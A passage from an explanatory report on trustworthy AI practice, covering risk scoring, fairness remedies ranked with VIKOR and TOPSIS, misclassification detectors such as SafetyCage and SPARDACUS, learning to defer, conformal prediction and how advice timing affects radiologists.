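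Seralidou and colleagues illustrate the method with a small online shop's customer-service chatbot. They rate manipulation of the chatbot's inputs 5 on all three scales, for a score of 125. The administrator's high maturity lowers the risk from very high to high, but the attackers' very high sophistication raises it back to very high. The shop has decided to address only very high risks immediately, so it acts on this one. Bias inherited from the training data scores 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 and ends up as a medium risk, which the shop accepts.

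That result comes from the threat scale, which suits attacks better than bias. A threat rating of 1 means something happens once in ten years, but a biased model may treat some customers worse every day. Bias also doesn't need an attacker, yet the attackers' sophistication raised its level from low to medium. A measured gap between groups would be a better basis for rating fairness than a frequency. The published example also contains slips, such as a score of 32 labelled "very high" when it is medium on the scale.

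Tsalapati and colleagues found another difficulty when they applied the first four phases to a fact-checking assistant. The assistant runs on language models from an outside supplier, so its developers cannot clean the training data or change the models' design. They marked 15 of the 24 controls as not applicable. If a team in this position put the other nine in place, it would have 38% of all the controls and a vulnerability of 4. If it counted only the applicable controls, it would have 100% and a vulnerability of 1, so the same system would appear to carry a quarter of the risk. Counting every control is safer, because the weaknesses remain even if only the supplier can fix them.

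Tsalapati and colleagues assessed each component in isolation, so their results do not show how a fault in one affects the others. They rated the likelihood that someone would evade detection as "never" for a component that matches claims against a local database, and once a year for one that searches the web. Developers can use such differences to decide where to start. A complete assessment would also need to follow causal chains, as Spyderisk does.

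### Finding candidates and ruling some out

In the Explore stage, the team searches its method cards for improvements that suit the system. Fairness methods can change the data before training (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the finished model's predictions (post-processing). A hospital that buys a finished model may be able to use only post-processing.

The team tries each candidate in a development environment and repeats the assessment. It can also combine methods. TOP's case study lists four pre-processing, three in-processing and two post-processing methods. Using at most one from each group gives 5 × 4 × 3 − 1 = 59 possible changes. The team can test them all if the model trains in minutes. If training takes days, Fikardos and colleagues suggest a search that predicts which combinations are worth trying.

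Testing matters because a fairness method can make a model less fair. In *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025) combined methods from different stages on two datasets used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Combinations often reduced bias more than single methods did, but some increased the gaps between groups, and the results differed between the datasets. A method therefore still needs testing even if its method card describes a success elsewhere.

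The team then removes any option that breaks a hard limit, a requirement that no other benefit can offset. A port might require that at least 85% of ships get the right berth slot, and that this share differ by no more than ten percentage points between large and small shipping lines.

Next, it can remove any dominated option, meaning one for which another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto front, and moving between them improves one criterion only by worsening another. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, treat the requirements for trustworthy AI as separate objectives with no common unit, so choosing between options on the front requires someone's preferences.

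Drawing the front also shows whether a trade-off exists. Chowdhry and colleagues trained models on 1,000 German loan records to be both accurate and fair between men and women, using six definitions of fairness. They had to give up accuracy to gain fairness under some definitions, but under others they found a model that was both fairer and more accurate than one trained for accuracy alone. A team that assumes fairness always reduces accuracy might never look for such a model.

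Fairness may need more than one axis. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems*, point out that balancing results between men and women can worsen them for other groups. Their example is glaucoma, an eye disease that is more common among Black people, for whom less data is available. A model could have a small gap between the sexes and a large one between races, and averaging the two would hide the larger gap.

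Many models also have a threshold that developers can adjust, so each has a set of possible results instead of just one. Özbulak and colleagues compare these sets by hypervolume, the share of the space of possible results that at least one of the model's settings matches or beats. In their simulation, one system covers 0.55 of the space and another covers 0.21. This comparison could help a hospital choose which system to buy before it decides how to set the threshold.

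### Ranking the rest with VIKOR

If several options remain, TOP puts them in a decision matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each criterion, which can be a metric or a risk level. A multi-criteria decision method then uses the organisation's weights to rank the options.

Suppose a port has three versions of its arrival system. Version A uses a retrained model. Version B also corrects for the small number of records from small shipping lines. Version C strengthens that correction and adds warnings to the planner's screen. Accuracy is the share of ships placed in the right slot, and the fairness gap is the difference in accuracy between large and small lines. Relative self-reliance (RSR) comes from a test with planners.

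| Option | Accuracy | Fairness gap (lower is better) | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

None of the three dominates another. Including RSR makes the ranking account for how well planners resist bad advice, which TOP's own case study does not do. The matrix also takes more work to fill in, because planners have to test every version. A port could reduce this work by first removing the versions that fail on accuracy or fairness.

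Ranking options by a weighted average, the obvious method, can rule out a balanced option that no other option dominates. Suppose one option is best on the first of two criteria and worst on the second, another is the reverse, and a third falls 60% short of the best on both. The third option's weighted average shortfall is 0.6 whatever the weights. One of the other two always has a shortfall of 0.5 or less, so the third can never win. Mannion and colleagues warn that weighted sums are hard to tune and can lead to an inferior choice.

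VIKOR, the method in TOP's case study, adds a second test. It first converts each score into a shortfall from 0 (the best of the options) to 1 (the worst):

*d*ᵢⱼ = (best score on *j* − score of option *i* on *j*) ÷ (best score on *j* − worst score on *j*).

For B's fairness gap, this is (0.04 − 0.10) ÷ (0.04 − 0.20) = 0.375. In the order accuracy, gap and RSR, the shortfalls are 0, 1 and 1 for A, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.5 for B, and 1, 0 and 0 for C. With *w*ⱼ as the weight of criterion *j*, VIKOR then calculates

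*S*ᵢ = the sum over all criteria of *w*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ,

*R*ᵢ = the largest single value of *w*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ,

*Q*ᵢ = *v* × (*S*ᵢ − *S*min) ÷ (*S*max − *S*min) + (1 − *v*) × (*R*ᵢ − *R*min) ÷ (*R*max − *R*min).

*S* is the total shortfall, as in a weighted average, and *R* is the worst single shortfall. *v* sets the balance between them and is usually 0.5. The option with the lowest *Q* ranks first.

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B has *S* = 0.30 + 0.075 + 0.10 = 0.475 and *R* = 0.30. *S* ranges from 0.40 to 0.60 across the options and *R* from 0.20 to 0.60, so

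*Q* for B = 0.5 × 0.075/0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10/0.40 = 0.3125.

| Weights (accuracy, gap, RSR) | *S* for A, B, C | *R* for A, B, C | *Q* for A, B, C | First | Compromise set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.400, 0.475, 0.600 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.600 | 0, 0.313, 1 | A | A and B |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.667, 0.458, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.167, 0.333 | 1, 0.188, 0.5 | B | B and C |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.800, 0.450, 0.200 | 0.400, 0.200, 0.200 | 1, 0.208, 0 | C | B and C |

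The last column shows the result of VIKOR's rule of acceptable advantage. With *m* options, the winner's *Q* must be at least 1/(*m* − 1) lower than the runner-up's, which is 0.5 here. Otherwise, the result is a compromise set of all the options whose *Q* is less than 0.5 above the winner's. (The winner must also have the lowest *S* or *R*, as it does in all three rows.) The top-ranked option depends on the weights, but B is in the compromise set every time.

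A port whose managers disagree about the weights might therefore choose B. It should be cautious about B's record, though, because the rule is lenient with only three options. With 11 options, the required advantage would be 0.1, and each of B's near misses would fall outside the set.

### The income-prediction case study

Fikardos and colleagues tried the procedure on the Adult dataset, which contains personal details from the 1994 US census. In their invented scenario, a bank uses logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict whether a customer earns more than $50,000 a year, and new rules require it to check for gender bias. They took the metrics and remedies from AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit.

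The researchers imagined the system at three stages. At the design stage, the bank has data but no model. Reweighting, which gives some records more influence so that sex and income become unrelated, removed the gap in the data, making it the obvious choice at this stage. The disparate impact remover, which edits the data so that men's and women's details look more alike, left the gap slightly larger than before. But when the researchers trained models on the treated data, the disparate impact remover gave higher accuracy and a smaller statistical parity difference than reweighting. Scores for the data alone can therefore be a poor guide to how the finished model will perform.

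The table gives the main results for the trained models. The last two columns are calculated from the published statistical parity difference and disparate impact.

| Model | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Men predicted to have high incomes | Women predicted to have high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.744 | −0.358 | −0.377 | 50% | 14% |
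| Reweighting | 0.713 | −0.071 | 0.029 | 32% | 25% |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.715 | −0.096 | −0.008 | 34% | 25% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.726 | −0.038 | 0.064 | 37% | 33% |
| Reject option classification | 0.714 | −0.040 | 0.041 | 44% | 40% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.664 | −0.210 | −0.460 | 21% | 0% |
| Prejudice remover | 0.668 | −0.218 | −0.473 | 22% | 0% |
| Gerry-Fair | 0.470 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
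| Calibrated equalised odds | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Fikardos and colleagues excluded the last four because their accuracy was below the limit of 0.7. Two of these have perfect fairness scores, but only because they predicted a high income for no one. Adversarial debiasing and the prejudice remover predicted high incomes for about a fifth of men and no women, which made the equal opportunity difference worse than in the unmodified model. A team that looked only at the statistical parity difference would have missed this, because that measure improved.

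They then ranked the remaining options with VIKOR, using *v* = 0.5 and six criteria: accuracy, the two differences in the table, disparate impact, the average odds difference (the average of the gaps in false alarm rates and detection rates) and the Theil index, which measures inequality between individuals.

| Weights | Choice during development | Choice at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Disparate impact remover | Disparate impact remover |
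| 80% on accuracy, 4% on each of the others | Unmodified model | Not reported |
| 80% on average odds difference, 4% on each of the others | Optimised pre-processing and disparate impact remover | Optimised pre-processing and disparate impact remover |

The choice in the second row is hard to defend because the unmodified model is outside the bank's acceptable range on all four measures of the gap between men and women. Fikardos and colleagues applied the accuracy limit to the new methods but kept the unmodified model in the matrix without applying the fairness limits to it. An existing system should have to meet the same limits as its possible replacements. If the unmodified model had been excluded, the disparate impact remover would have been the most accurate option left and would have won under these weights too.

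Weighting the six criteria equally also gives fairness more influence than accuracy. Four of the criteria compare men with women, so this comparison receives two thirds of the total weight and accuracy one sixth. Statistical parity difference and disparate impact are both calculated from the same two percentages, so those percentages count twice. A team can avoid this by first setting weights for accuracy and fairness, then dividing each weight among its metrics.

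The winning model's predictions could also harm some women in ways that the fairness scores do not measure. In the untreated data, which the researchers use as a baseline for comparing the data treatments, about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes. The unmodified model predicted high incomes for 14% of women, and the disparate impact remover raised this to 33%. That might be harmless if the bank is choosing whom to invite to an event, but if it is setting credit limits, some women could receive loans they cannot afford.

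The case study shows that a team can carry out the steps of TOP and that weights can change the outcome, but not that TOP improves decisions. The bank and its systems are hypothetical, the remedies address only fairness, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not use a full risk assessment. No bank employee saw a prediction or made a decision, so the study cannot show whether the fairer model would have led to fairer lending.

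### Letting a gain pay for a harm

Critics of weighting object that it lets an improvement for some people make up for harm to others. In the port example, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, one more percentage point of accuracy reduces *S* by 0.15, and a fairness gap that is 12 points wider increases it by the same amount. The weights thus allow much worse treatment of small lines in return for a slightly more accurate model. Few managers would openly agree to this, but they might approve the weights without noticing. A team should therefore work out such exchange rates from its weights and show them to the people who chose the weights.

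VIKOR's *R* term penalises the worst single shortfall after multiplying each shortfall by its weight, so it does little to protect people whose interests have a low weight. For example, Option A has the lowest *R* when fairness and RSR each have a weight of 0.2, even though it is the worst of the three options on both.

Hard limits are a better answer. If the port allows a gap of no more than 0.10, A drops out before the ranking, and B wins even under the weights that had favoured A. However, a limit of 0.10 rejects a gap of 0.101 and accepts one of 0.099, even when the test is too small to distinguish them. Strict limits can also rule out every candidate. In that case the port should not keep its old model by default, since that model may break the limits by more than any of the candidates.

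Mannion and colleagues suggest another approach, the Generalised Gini Welfare Index, which scores each option for each affected party and gives the most weight to whoever does worst. Suppose one plan is worth 0.9 to the port, 0.9 to large lines and 0.3 to small lines, and another is worth 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first has the higher average (0.70 against 0.67), but with weights of 0.5 for the worst-off party, 0.3 for the next and 0.2 for the best-off, the second scores higher (0.65 against 0.60). This protects whichever group comes off worst, and nobody has to name that group in advance. But the port has to find out what each plan is worth to people who never use the system, and someone still has to choose the weights.

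### How far the method decides the winner

Fikardos and colleagues accept that a different ranking method, or different settings for the same one, may change the choice. They name TOPSIS as an alternative to VIKOR. TOPSIS divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its column, multiplies the result by the weight, and measures how close each option is to the best and worst values. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, C scores 0.90, B 0.61 and A 0.10, where 1 is ideal, which reverses the order VIKOR gave.

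VIKOR and TOPSIS give different results because they scale the criteria differently. VIKOR stretches the accuracy range of 0.86 to 0.90 to the full scale, so C gets the worst possible score for accuracy. TOPSIS leaves the three accuracies close together, so the much larger relative differences in the fairness gap decide the result.

Smaller changes can also alter the ranking. With equal weights, B beats C under VIKOR only while *v* is below about 0.73. Adding a dominated option can change the winner too. Suppose a developer adds D, with an accuracy of 0.70, a gap of 0.20 and an RSR of 0.50. A dominates D, so nobody should choose D, but it extends the range of accuracy from 0.04 to 0.20. C's accuracy shortfall is then much smaller relative to the range, and with equal weights C ranks ahead of B.

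The choice of method should depend on how the port obtained its weights. If it used swing weighting, the planners said how much they valued improving accuracy from the worst available level to the best. VIKOR scales each criterion over that same range, so these weights suit VIKOR but not TOPSIS, which uses a different scale. Weights from a general question about importance suit neither method well.

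The port can deal with the problem of D by removing dominated options before the ranking. It can also set the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0.80 and 0.95 for accuracy, and ask planners to weigh those ranges. Adding an option within those ranges would then not change the other options' shortfalls. The team can also repeat the ranking with other plausible weights, other values of *v*, and each score moved up or down by its margin of error. An option that ranks first nearly every time is a safe choice. If the top option keeps changing, the ranking can't narrow the choice any further, and the managers have to debate what matters most.

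### Applying the choice

TOP treats the ranking as a recommendation. In the Enhance stage, human supervisors see the current system's assessment and the expected results of each option, then decide which option to apply. They may have good reasons to depart from the ranking. Reject option classification, for example, changes low-confidence predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, so the bank would need to use each customer's sex to make predictions. Some countries forbid lenders to do this. Other methods need more computing power and could slow a system that has to respond within seconds.

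Once the supervisors have approved a change, developers apply it to the data, the model or its outputs and update the documentation cards. Because an improvement that worked in the development environment may behave differently with live data, the team then reassesses the finished system and keeps monitoring it in use. If the results get worse or the requirements change, the process returns to the Identify stage.

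## Deciding which cases go to a person

After a port chooses the best version of its arrival model, it still has to decide which predictions a planner should examine. Examining more predictions can catch more errors but takes more time. Deferral means passing a case from the AI to a person, using either a fixed rule or a policy that software learns from past decisions.

### Four ways to divide the work

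| Arrangement | In the port | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises on every case | The planner sees a prediction for each ship and decides | Mistakes are serious, or the law requires a person to decide | It takes the most time, and planners may stop checking |
| The AI decides unless a detector flags the case | The software assigns most berths, and the planner handles doubtful ships | Most cases are routine, and people can reverse most errors cheaply | Nobody examines the errors that the detector misses |
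| The person decides and the AI checks | The planner assigns a berth, and the software warns of a conflict with its prediction | Operators are more accurate than the AI, or need to keep their skills | It saves no work, and false warnings interrupt people |
| The AI narrows the options | The software offers the two or three likeliest berth slots | There are many possible answers, and the operator knows things the AI does not | The right answer may be missing from the list |

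Having a person review only the flagged cases saves the most work. At five minutes per ship, reviewing 200 flagged ships instead of all 1,000 cuts the work from about 83 hours to 17.

Checking works best when the AI issues a warning only if its confidence is high. In the port test described earlier, 40% of its warnings would have been wrong if it had warned planners about every disagreement. Limiting warnings to high-confidence cases would have reduced that to 20%.

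### What a flag is worth

Suppose an AI makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases. A misclassification detector, a second model that estimates whether a prediction is wrong, flags 200 of the cases, including 90 of the errors.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Flagged | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

If people decide the flagged cases and get 75% of them right, the total is 740 + 150 = 890, and accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. They might, for example, correct 70 of the AI's 90 errors and spoil 30 of its 110 right answers. In general,

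change in accuracy = share flagged × (people's accuracy on flagged cases − AI's accuracy on flagged cases),

which here is 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.04. The break-even point is 55%, the AI's own accuracy on the flagged cases. People who do worse than that lower the overall accuracy, however good they are at other cases.

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, use the same four counts for a safety wrapper, software that withholds doubtful predictions. Withholding alone cannot raise the number of right answers. In this example, it cuts right answers from 850 to 740 and wrong answers from 150 to 60. An automatic system can respond more easily to a missing answer than to a wrong one. But a port cannot leave gaps in its berth plan, so a planner has to handle the ships whose predictions are withheld.

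### Confidence thresholds

Many classifiers give each possible answer a probability and choose the answer with the highest one. The simplest misclassification detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), flags a prediction when that highest probability is below a threshold. SINTEF's *Building Trust in AI systems with missclassification detectors*, a presentation on its work for THEMIS 5.0, applies MSP with a threshold of 0.62 to a model that rates a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer as low, medium or high. The detector flags a "high risk" prediction with a probability of 0.35 and passes one with 0.81. A "low risk" prediction with 0.67 also passes, but comes with advice to interpret it with care.

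In SINTEF's test, 77% of the flagged predictions were wrong, so a clinician who was right about more than 23% of them would improve on the AI. SINTEF does not report what share of all errors the detector caught, which a hospital would need to know before leaving unflagged predictions unchecked.

DOCTOR, another detector, flags a prediction when the estimated odds that it is wrong are too high. One version squares the probability of each possible answer, adds the squares to get *s*, and calculates the odds as (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give odds of 1, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 1.67. MSP would treat these two cases alike because it uses only the highest probability, which is 0.50 in both. When there are only two possible answers, DOCTOR and MSP rank cases in the same order.

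A team also has to choose the threshold. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, recommend the threshold that gives the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on data that the team did not use to train the classifier:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* is the number of errors flagged, *FP* the number of correct predictions flagged, *FN* the number of errors missed and *TN* the number of correct predictions not flagged. A perfect detector scores 1 and random flagging scores about 0. The detector in the flagging example scores 0.42.

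The MCC takes no account of what a review costs or how much harm an error does. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, provide a formula that does. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs *β*, and solving the case personally costs *λ* in time and effort. If the person is right with probability *a*, accepting the AI's answer pays when the AI's confidence is at least

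*a* − *λ* ÷ (1 + *β*).

For a planner who is right 80% of the time, with *λ* = 0.1 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 0.75. If a wrong berth costs four times as much, the threshold rises to 0.78. The formula assumes that the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and that the person is equally accurate on every case.

### SafetyCage and SPARDACUS

A neural network can make a wrong prediction with high confidence, so SINTEF's researchers also looked for signs of error inside the network. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a function. In *SafetyCage*, Johnsen and Remonato record these sums and compare them with sums from earlier, correct predictions. They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

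1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep the ones it classifies correctly. For each digit, record the neurons' sums, their averages and how they vary together.
2. Run a new image through the network, and record the predicted digit (say, a 5) and the sums.
3. Measure how far these sums are from the average for correctly classified 5s.
4. Convert the distance into a p-value, which estimates what share of correctly classified 5s would be at least as far from the average.
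5. Flag the prediction if the p-value is below a chosen limit.

The distance is *U* = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*), where *z* is the list of new sums, *μ* the list of averages and Σ the matrix that describes how the sums vary together. For a single neuron whose sums have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a sum of 16 is three standard deviations above the average, so *U* = 9. If the sums follow a normal distribution, the p-value is about 0.003.

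The network misclassified 196 of 10,000 test images. The version of SafetyCage with the highest MCC (0.31) used only the last hidden layer. It flagged 117 of the errors (60%) and 526 correct predictions (5.4%), so about four in five flags were false alarms. Another version caught 93% of the errors but flagged about 2,900 images, or roughly 35 extra reviews for each extra error caught. Johnsen and Remonato argue that catching errors matters more in critical operations, but accept that too many false alarms would make operators lose trust in the method.

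The p-value limit in the best version was about 0.00000000002. If the sums had followed normal distributions, such a low limit would have flagged almost nothing, so a team should treat these p-values as scores, not probabilities. Johnsen and Remonato appear to have chosen the limit on the test images, which would make the result slightly optimistic.

*SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025) describes SPARDACUS, a later detector from the same group that also learns from errors. The method records the neurons' outputs for right and wrong predictions, separately for each class and layer. It then looks for the weighted combination of neurons that best separates right from wrong, as measured by the Wasserstein distance (how far, on average, the values in one group would have to move to match the other). This reduces each new prediction to a single number, from which the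 method calculates p-values to confirm or reject the predicted class.

SPARDACUS performed about as well as two leading methods. For the models tested, the output layer was the most useful source of information, and adding earlier layers did not necessarily help. A hospital that can see only the output of a model it bought may therefore lose little useful information.

Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues now use the name SafetyCage for a broader procedure, in which any detector can flag a prediction and the software then helps the operator investigate it. They tried it on three tasks.

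| Task | Detector | Accuracy of the AI | Detector's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | SPARDACUS | 97% | 0.48 |
| Predicting heart disease | DOCTOR | 85% | 0.45 |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | MSP | Not reported | 0.38 |

The heart disease detector flagged 30 patients, 13% of the test set. It was right about whether the AI had erred in 87% of cases, barely better than the 85% for a detector that never flagged anyone. The published percentages imply that about 17 of the 30 flagged cases were real AI errors and that the detector missed about as many. The AI would then have been right about 43% of the flagged patients, so referring them to a clinician would improve accuracy only if the clinician were right more often than that.

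To help operators investigate, the software can show similar past errors, check whether the case is unusual, or change the input slightly to see whether the prediction changes. When the network misread a 9 as a 5, the software showed five similar images that the network had also misread as 5s. For one heart patient, it found that the age was extreme. Seven of ten paraphrases of a misjudged film review reversed the prediction. These clues suggest what caused the errors but don't prove it, and a paraphrase can change a review's meaning. No operators took part in these tests, and SINTEF's presentation lists pilot trials as further work.

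SPARDACUS would not work on the port's XGBoost model, which has no neurons to record. If the model chooses between berth slots, the port could use MSP, DOCTOR or SPROUT. SPROUT, a safety wrapper from Zoppi and colleagues, combines several signs of uncertainty, including how evenly the probabilities are spread, whether other classifiers agree and whether similar inputs receive the same prediction. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 35 datasets with more than 20 classifiers in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*. It consistently rejected a significant share of the errors, and sometimes all of them. The port would also need to know the number of false alarms, because a detector can catch every error by flagging every case.

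### Learning to defer

These detectors estimate whether the AI is wrong, but they ignore whether a person would do better. Learning to defer considers both. In the standard version, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out, the system learns a classifier *h* and a deferral rule *r*. For a case *x*, *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI decides. If *y* is the right answer and *m* the person's answer, training tries to minimise

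E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + *r*(*x*) × 1(*m* ≠ *y*)],

where E is the average over cases and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the error rate of the whole arrangement. The best rule is to defer when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ the highest probability of any answer given *x*.

Suppose an AI's confidence is 60% for each of two ships. Planners are right 75% of the time about ships like the first, because they can phone a pilot who knows the route, but only 50% of the time about ships like the second. Learning to defer refers only the first case to a planner, whereas a confidence threshold would treat both cases the same.

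Developers add "defer to the expert" to the classifier's possible answers. Training rewards the right answer in every case, and also rewards deferring in cases the expert got right. Developers therefore need many past cases with both the expert's decision and the right answer, which a hospital may not have.

The basic objective also assumes that people's time is unlimited and that using it has no downside. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds lower and upper limits on the share of cases sent to a person. For example, limits of 55% and 65% leave about 40% of cases to the AI. During training, the software increases a penalty whenever the share falls outside the limits.

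### Narrowing the options with prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's single answer into a set of plausible ones. The port could set aside 99 past arrivals that it did not use for training. It scores each arrival as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct berth slot. For 90% coverage, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, since 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new ship contains every slot with a probability of at least 0.15. A ship with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 for four slots would get a set containing the first two.

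The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*,

with *α* = 0.10 here. It holds even for a poor model, although the sets will then be large. It requires exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. A new shipping route or a change in the weather can break this assumption. Retraining the model on the 99 arrivals would also break it.

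The guarantee is an average over all cases. If one ship in ten arrives in a storm, the sets could reach 90% overall while containing the right slot for 95% of calm-weather ships but only 45% of storm ships. The port could calibrate the two groups separately if it has enough storm arrivals.

The software can also use sets to decide when to defer to a planner. It assigns the berth itself when the set contains one slot and sends the ship to a planner when the set contains more. If planners can choose only from the set, they will be wrong whenever it omits the right slot, so the port should let them override it.

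### Training the model for the team

Developers usually train a model to be accurate on its own and add a deferral rule later. Bansal and colleagues instead train the model to perform well together with its user. In their set-up, the user accepts confident recommendations and solves the other cases without the model's help. Since the model's accuracy on those other cases does not affect the joint result, training can aim for more recommendations that are both confident and correct, even if overall accuracy falls. Unlike in learning to defer, the user decides which cases to solve alone.

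The most accurate model is not always the best one to work with. Experiments on two artificial and four real datasets, with two types of model, compared ordinary training with training for the team result. They assumed a user who was always right when solving a case, with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, so the user accepted advice at a confidence of 0.75 or more. On one artificial dataset, training for the team result made a simple linear model 16.5 percentage points less accurate but raised the average payoff from actual outcomes from 0.593 to 0.654.

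The real datasets covered loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The new training usually raised the payoff calculated from the model's confidence scores, but the payoff from actual outcomes fell on all four datasets with both types of model. On hospital deaths, for example, the linear model's calculated payoff rose by 0.066 and its actual payoff fell by 0.035.

In four of these eight comparisons, the payoff after the new training was exactly 0.500, which is what the user would earn by solving every case alone (1 − 0.5). The new training had apparently produced a model that was never confident enough for the user to accept its advice. On credit risk, the linear model had earned 0.575 with ordinary training, so the new training lowered the payoff. Bansal and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they searched exhaustively for the best model on simplified data, so the optimisation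 method was not the only cause. Their users were simulated, and real users may not follow a confidence threshold as consistently.

### Where deferral goes wrong

The gain of four percentage points in the flagging example depends on people being right about 75% of the flagged cases. Planners who are right about 80% of all ships may still fall short of that. They could be right about 700 of the 800 unflagged ships but only 100 of the 200 flagged ones, because a missing transponder signal in a storm misleads them as much as it misleads the AI. Sending them the flagged ships would then reduce overall accuracy to 84%, compared with 85% for the AI alone. The port should therefore test planners on past flagged cases. If they will see the AI's answer at work, they should also see it during the test, since automation bias could pull their accuracy towards the AI's 55% on flagged cases.

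Reviewers also tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In a set of crowdsourced image labels, Mou and colleagues also identified nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. If planners in the flagging example get 75 of the first 100 flagged cases right but only 50 of the next 100, the total number of correct decisions is 865. Leaving the second hundred to the AI, which gets 55 of them right, would raise the total to 870.

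A deferral policy can adapt as a person's performance changes. Zhang and colleagues' system counts how many cases the person has already handled, while Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the person's recent decisions were right. In practice, that record would cover only deferred cases, and the right answers may arrive late or never. Both groups report better accuracy than with fixed policies, but they tested simulated experts. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, people warm up, then decline and never recover within a session, whereas a real planner might improve after lunch. Evidence from working clinicians, such as a breast-screening trial that used AI scores to assign readers, is a better guide to real use.

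Detectors can fail when data change. Johnsen and Remonato also tried SafetyCage on a network that classified only 49% of photographs correctly. Right and wrong predictions looked alike inside the network, and the flags were about as good as random guesses. A change in inputs could cause a similar failure with a good model. If the AI in the flagging example starts making 250 errors and the detector still flags 200 cases, but at random, about 50 of them will be errors. The AI is then right about 75% of the flagged cases, so sending them to people who also get 75% right doesn't improve accuracy. The number of flags stays the same, so the port would notice the problem only if it also checked some unflagged cases.

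Switching to another detector in advance may not solve this. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares detectors on several image datasets. Scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at finding ordinary errors, but for one common type of network, scores based on an image's position in the network's internal representation did better when the new images differed strongly from the training data. A port that expects both problems may need two detectors.

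A policy can also work well with one group of operators and fail with another. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) combines real people's image labels into three simulated experts, each reliable on different categories. One is good at frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and another at cars, birds, cats and deer. A policy that had learned to send pictures of ships to the first expert would make mistakes if the second took over. The paper's method learns during use which expert suits which image, and it chose more accurate experts than random selection did.

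A port that hires new planners could ask each one to decide 50 flagged cases from the past. If a planner gets 75% right, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the port can be fairly confident that the planner beats the AI's 55%. A planner who gets 60% right might be no better than the AI, and the port would need to test more cases before relying on that planner's reviews.

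## Presenting advice so that people can judge it

When a case goes to a person, how the screen presents the AI's advice affects how well they judge it. A designer chooses when the advice appears, whether it comes with a confidence score or an explanation, and what the person must do before accepting it. The software can also vary these choices from case to case.

### Before or after the operator's own judgement

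An operator who sees advice first may anchor on it, which means starting from it and adjusting too little. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tests this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis. The screen showed the AI's confidence for each finding, with a red triangle if that confidence was 60% or more.

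The radiologists who saw everything at once marked a finding as present in 48% of cases when the AI's confidence was between 60% and 65%, but in only 20% when it was between 55% and 59%. A few points of confidence cannot justify such a jump, so the radiologists were probably responding to the triangle. For those who diagnosed first, the figures were 40% and 25%.

Diagnosing first reduced the AI's influence on these radiologists, but they then rarely changed their answers. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Overall accuracy was 91% with immediate advice and 90% with delayed advice, against 94% for the AI alone. These percentages are hard to interpret because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have been 93% accurate while missing every problem.

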